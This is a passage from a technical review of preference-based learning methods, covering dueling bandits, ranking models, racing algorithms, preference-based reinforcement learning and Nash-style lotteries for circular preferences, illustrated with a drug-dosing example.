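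They tested the method on the same eight Bundesliga teams as before. With a strict tolerance, it needed about a quarter fewer comparisons than sampling every pair equally. The largest reduction was 64 per cent, but that test allowed a team to be up to four places out of position in a ranking of eight. The method also ignored any margin below 0.1 in that test. With that much error allowed, the ranking would be little use for choosing the best three.

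For the second route, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, assumed that preferences follow a Mallows model. In this model, each judgement comes from a random ranking near one central ranking. The probability of a ranking r is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs that r orders differently from the central ranking, and φ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller φ is, the more closely the judgements agree.

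The useful consequence is that no contest is very close. Neighbours in the central ranking are the hardest to separate, and the better one still wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 62.5 per cent when φ is 0.6. The learner can therefore run a simple knockout. It compares a champion with a random challenger until the confidence interval excludes one half, keeps the winner and moves on to the next challenger. This takes K − 1 duels, and the total number of comparisons is of the order of

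(K/ρ²)·log(K/(δρ)), where ρ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

To rank all the options, the algorithm uses merge sort, which adds roughly another factor of log K.

Under the model, every pair of neighbours in the ranking is equally hard to separate, so a single near-tie greatly increases the bound. If the better of two neighbours wins only 51 per cent of the time, φ must be about 0.96 for the whole ranking, and the bound becomes more than 150 times larger than at φ = 0.6.

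Szörényi and colleagues used the more flexible Plackett-Luce model, in which each option i has a positive skill vᵢ and beats option j with probability vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models, with vᵢ equal to the exponential of option i's score. The group had come to assume, as designers of reward models do, that each option has a hidden number. Without features to describe the options, though, knowing the skills of old options doesn't help estimate the skill of a new one.

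The first step of their algorithm comes from the sorting method QuickSort. It picks an option at random as the pivot, compares each of the others with it once, and splits them into those that beat the pivot and those that lost. It then counts every option in the upper group as having beaten every option in the lower group, without comparing them directly. With seven options, of which three beat the pivot and three lose to it, six comparisons give results for 15 pairs.

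The inferred results have the right probabilities. Suppose the pivot has skill v_p. Option i lands above the pivot and j below it with probability

vᵢ/(vᵢ + v_p) · v_p/(vⱼ + v_p),

and the reverse happens with probability

vⱼ/(vⱼ + v_p) · v_p/(vᵢ + v_p).

The denominators are the same, so the odds are vᵢ to vⱼ, as in a direct contest. If the model holds, the algorithm finds a nearly best option using on the order of K·log K comparisons. The paper reports that, when the model was correct, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than the two algorithms by Yue and his co-authors.

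If preferences are cyclic, the same step produces false evidence. Take the dosing rules A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 5/9 of comparisons. With C as the pivot, A lands above it and B below it with probability 4/9 · 4/9 = 16/81, while B lands above and A below with probability 5/9 · 5/9 = 25/81. When the pivot separates them, the algorithm would therefore infer that B beats A about 61 per cent of the time, although A beats B more often than not.

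| Assumption | What the learner finds | Comparisons, as K grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | The best κ options | K² log K |
| None, with small errors allowed | An approximate ranking | Up to about K² log K, less with a looser tolerance |
| Mallows model | The best option | K log K |
| Mallows model | The whole ranking | K (log K)² |
| Plackett-Luce model | A nearly best option | K log K |

These savings matter most when there are many options. The introductions to both 2014 papers mention crowdsourced judgements and the ranking of Xbox players, where K can be in the thousands. A generation of the dosing search had only seven policies, so a knockout would have reduced 21 contests to six. That would have helped, but the search needed many evaluations mainly because the contests were close, and a 52 per cent win rate is hard to detect whatever is assumed about the order of the policies.

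### Races between algorithms and language models

The race has a close counterpart in the testing of optimisation programs. In *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026) compare programs that may be stopped at any time. They run the programs on randomly chosen problems and estimate how often one is ahead of another after a given amount of computing, counting ties as half a win. The Marburg group used the same win probability for policies. Their race, Polarbear, drops a program once another beats it at every stopping time and runs only programs whose comparisons are still undecided.

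Polarbear replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bayesian probabilities. With a uniform prior, five straight wins give a program a 98 per cent probability of being the better of the two. In the 2014 dosing races, a perfect record counted as a certain win only after 19 rollouts of each policy. The Bayesian guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds on average over the cases the prior describes, and only if the statistical model is exactly right.

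Wurth and colleagues measured the errors on seven collections of recorded runs. Models that estimated each pair separately made no more errors than their probabilities implied, except when the prior was too confident at the start. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, which give each program a single rating, made more errors than their probabilities implied. This is direct evidence against the assumption the group's later papers used to save work, although it comes from optimisation programs, not human judges.

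The tests also support racing. The number of problems needed varied severalfold between repetitions on the same collection. A fixed test on 1,000 problems would have used more runs than the races did on average, and would still have left some pairs undecided in nearly half the cases. The authors credit F-race and irace, earlier racing methods also used to configure algorithms, so this work seems to have developed in parallel with the Marburg method rather than from it.

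*Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Wang and Li, 2025) came closer to the original combination of evolution and Copeland scores. Its search looks for designs that balance several goals, and a person compares pairs of designs. A population often has more than 100 designs, far too many to compare every pair, so the program groups similar designs into clusters and treats each cluster as one option. A dueling bandit algorithm picks two clusters, and the person compares one random design from each. With 100 designs in 10 clusters, there are 45 pairs of clusters instead of 4,950 pairs of designs.

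The guarantee assumes that every design in the best cluster beats every design outside it, which is unlikely near the edges of a cluster. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 48 problems, including RNA sequence design, and report that it worked well.

After each round of questions, the program fits a bell-shaped distribution around the winning designs, and it combines the distributions from all rounds to guide the search. The paper describes the method as free of any reward model, but unlike the race, it carries old answers over to new designs, as a reward model does.

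Language models are policies too, and people regularly compare them as wholes. Chatbot Arena shows users two models' answers to the same prompt and ranks the models by the users' votes. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, use such votes to decide which model should answer which prompt. Their method collects more comparisons where its estimates are less certain, and on three sets of real comparisons it found the best models with fewer votes than uniform sampling.

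Roy and colleagues cite the published version of the Paderborn survey of dueling bandits, but their method gives each model a Bradley-Terry score for each prompt. They note that no set of scores can represent circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so they define the target as the scores that come closest to the true win probabilities. If the margins in the circle are equal, those scores are all equal, and the choice among the models is arbitrary.

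### Learning from pairs of rollouts

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller and colleagues cite the 2013 racing method but base their own on Self-Sparring, a dueling bandit algorithm. Their program keeps one probability distribution over how the environment works and another over the reward for each action in each state.

1. It draws two complete sets of guesses from these distributions.
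2. It calculates the best policy for each set.
3. It runs each policy once, and the judge picks the better rollout.
4. It updates both distributions.

Two policies duel in every round, but the program learns about rewards. Suppose a patient takes a high dose twice in one rollout and a low dose twice in the other, always in the same state, and the judge prefers the first. The program records the difference in how often each action occurred, x = (2, −2), and codes the result as y = ½. Its estimate of the rewards is the ridge regression

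r̂ = (λI + xxᵀ)⁻¹·yx,

where I is the identity matrix and λ, set to 1 here, holds the estimates close to zero. This gives 0.11 for the high dose and −0.11 for the low dose. The judge compared only whole rollouts, but the program now has an opinion about each dose.

Novoseller and colleagues proved that the average regret per step tends to zero under a simplified model of the judge, and they believed this was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. In three simulated tasks, their method clearly beat an earlier one by Wirth and Fürnkranz and came close to one that was given the numerical rewards. The tasks were small because the method requires a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. For the mountain car task, the researchers divided the positions and speeds into 100 states, which gives 300 combinations with three actions.

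*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shares the race's goal of finding a good final policy, without penalizing poor choices along the way. The method starts with old comparisons from a judge who may be unreliable. It models the judge with two numbers, one for how consistently the judge chooses and one for how well the judge knows the true reward. It builds a prior from the old comparisons, then collects new ones with much the same procedure as Novoseller's, drawing two policies and having their rollouts compared.

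They present preference-based learning as an alternative to reward models, which can be wrong or exploited, but their program still keeps a distribution over rewards and assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. The distribution gives it a measure of its own uncertainty, which a single fitted reward model lacks. It did better than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in two test environments, where it could request new comparisons and DPO could not. They cite a 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier for earlier work on bandits with preferences.

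Zhang and Ying's *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) is the closest modern counterpart to the Marburg search. They cite the 2014 article and call its method a heuristic evolutionary algorithm. Their method also changes the policy parameters θ at random and compares the resulting rollouts, but it updates θ without first trying to establish which policy is better.

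The program shifts θ slightly in a random direction v, runs the old and new policies, and asks several people to compare the two rollouts. The share of votes is used to estimate how much better one rollout is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60 votes out of 100 correspond to a difference of ln(60/40) = 0.41. The program averages these differences over several pairs of rollouts and repeats the process for several random directions. It then moves θ further along the directions that helped and away from those that did not. A wrong answer slightly changes one small step, whereas a race uses most of its comparisons to avoid wrong answers.

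The formula estimates the size of the difference entirely from how much the judges disagree. If all 100 people preferred the same rollout, it would give an infinite difference, so the estimate needs a limit. A fixed rule like the one in the dosing experiments always gives the same result, so applying it 100 times would add no information.

Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that no small change improves. The bound on its remaining error is of the order of

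Hd/T + d²·√(log M)/√M + Hd·√d/√N,

where d is the number of parameters, H the length of a rollout, T the number of steps, N the number of random directions per step and M the number of people who judge each pair. If d doubles, keeping every term at its old size takes twice as many steps, eight times as many directions and about 16 times as many judges, or roughly 256 times as many judgements overall. Real problems may need far fewer, since this is only an upper bound. In their simulations, the method did better than Direct Preference Optimization and a standard method with a reward model.

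They also mention a similar method by Tang and colleagues, which assumes that someone can rank whole policies without error. The Marburg race was designed to produce that ranking.

Size was one of the old obstacles to searching over whole policies. Standard CMA-ES becomes impractical with a million parameters, but in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a simpler evolution strategy to train language models with up to eight billion. It adds random noise to all the parameters, tests 30 altered copies of the model, and moves the original towards the copies that scored well. Unlike CMA-ES, it does not adapt the shape of the search region, so it has no covariance matrix to store. On an arithmetic puzzle, it raised the accuracy of a model with three billion parameters from 10 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best reinforcement learning method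 they tried.

Their review of earlier evolution strategies does not include the Marburg search, and they used numerical scores throughout. They mention replacing the scores with rankings as a common refinement, which they left out for simplicity, and comparisons could supply those rankings. Thirty copies form 435 pairs, so judging each pair just once would take 435 judgements per update, which only an automatic judge could provide for long. Size no longer rules out an evolutionary search based on comparisons, but the number of judgements needed still does when the judges are people.

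### A lottery that no rival beats

When policies beat one another in a circle, the Copeland score ties them. Paul Weng, a co-author of the Marburg papers, later worked with Hugo Gilbert and others on the alternative, a lottery over policies that no single policy beats on average. Buffet and colleagues report that the group proposed this lottery in 2015 and showed in 2016 how to learn it by trial and error, without a model of the environment. The learning algorithm adjusts two sets of estimates at different speeds, so that the slower set stays almost fixed while the faster one adjusts.

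For three policies, the lottery follows from simple algebra. Let a be the margin by which A beats B, b the margin by which B beats C, and c the margin by which C beats A, and let the lottery choose them with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. Playing A against the lottery gains a·p_B and loses c·p_C, and the two must balance. The same holds for B and C, so

a·p_B = c·p_C,  b·p_C = a·p_A,  c·p_A = b·p_B.

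The solution is p_A : p_B : p_C = b : c : a. Each policy's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the dosing example all three margins are equal, so each policy gets one third.

The lottery is also less affected by near-copies. Adding a slightly better copy of C pushed A below B in the Copeland ranking, but in the lottery the copy takes C's one-third probability, and A and B keep theirs.

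The lottery is no better than the Copeland score at weighing deaths against cures. Among P, Q and R, it always selects P, even though 49 per cent of patients die under that policy.

A lottery suits a language model, which already chooses its words at random, though it may be an odd way to treat a patient. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed this approach for language models. It replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. The preference model can represent circular preferences because it doesn't score each response separately. The language model was then trained towards the equilibrium, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

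Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplified training by letting a policy play against itself. Their method samples several rollouts from one policy and rewards each according to the share of the others it beats. Suppose a policy behaves like A half of the time and like B and C a quarter of the time each. A then wins 50 per cent of its comparisons, B 48.6 per cent and C 51.4 per cent. Training makes C more common because C beats A, the most frequent behaviour, and B then becomes the better choice. The shares may keep cycling, but with a suitable learning rule their averages over time each approach one third.

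Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) made this practical for large models in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. Estimating how often each response beats the others takes many comparisons, so they derived a loss to minimise directly on pairs of responses, much as Direct Preference Optimization does. Swamy and colleagues took the lottery from social choice theory, where the Marburg group had also found the Copeland score.

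How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences are circular. In a 1954 experiment, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the best looking and the third the richest, and each ranked second on one of the other qualities and last on the remaining one. Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, gave circular answers. The group's majority choices were also circular, with the first partner beating the second by 39 votes to 23, the second beating the third by 57 to 5, and the third beating the first by 33 to 29.

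The Copeland scores are tied, but the lottery gives the first partner 72 per cent, the second 6 per cent and the third 22 per cent. If three students had changed their answer in the closest contest, the first partner would have beaten both rivals and received 100 per cent. May chose the qualities so that each partner was better than the next on two out of three, which makes circular preferences more likely. The 27 per cent rate of circular preferences is therefore probably well above the rate for ordinary choices. But a choice between treatments that differ in survival, tumour size and toxicity could have the same structure.

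Automatic judges can also be inconsistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found circular preferences when a language model compared the answers of other models, so the ranking of the models depended on which one was chosen as the common opponent. To address this, they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all the results, which averages out the circular preferences instead of representing them.

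There is some evidence that training towards the lottery works better than training on a reward model. Swamy and colleagues report that their method learned more efficiently than reward models on simulated control tasks and handled circular preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report higher win rates on chat benchmarks than leading methods that collect new comparisons during training. The chat results do not show that handling circular preferences caused the improvement, because the methods also differ in their loss functions and in the models that supplied the judgements. Either difference could improve the answers even if every preference fitted on a single scale.
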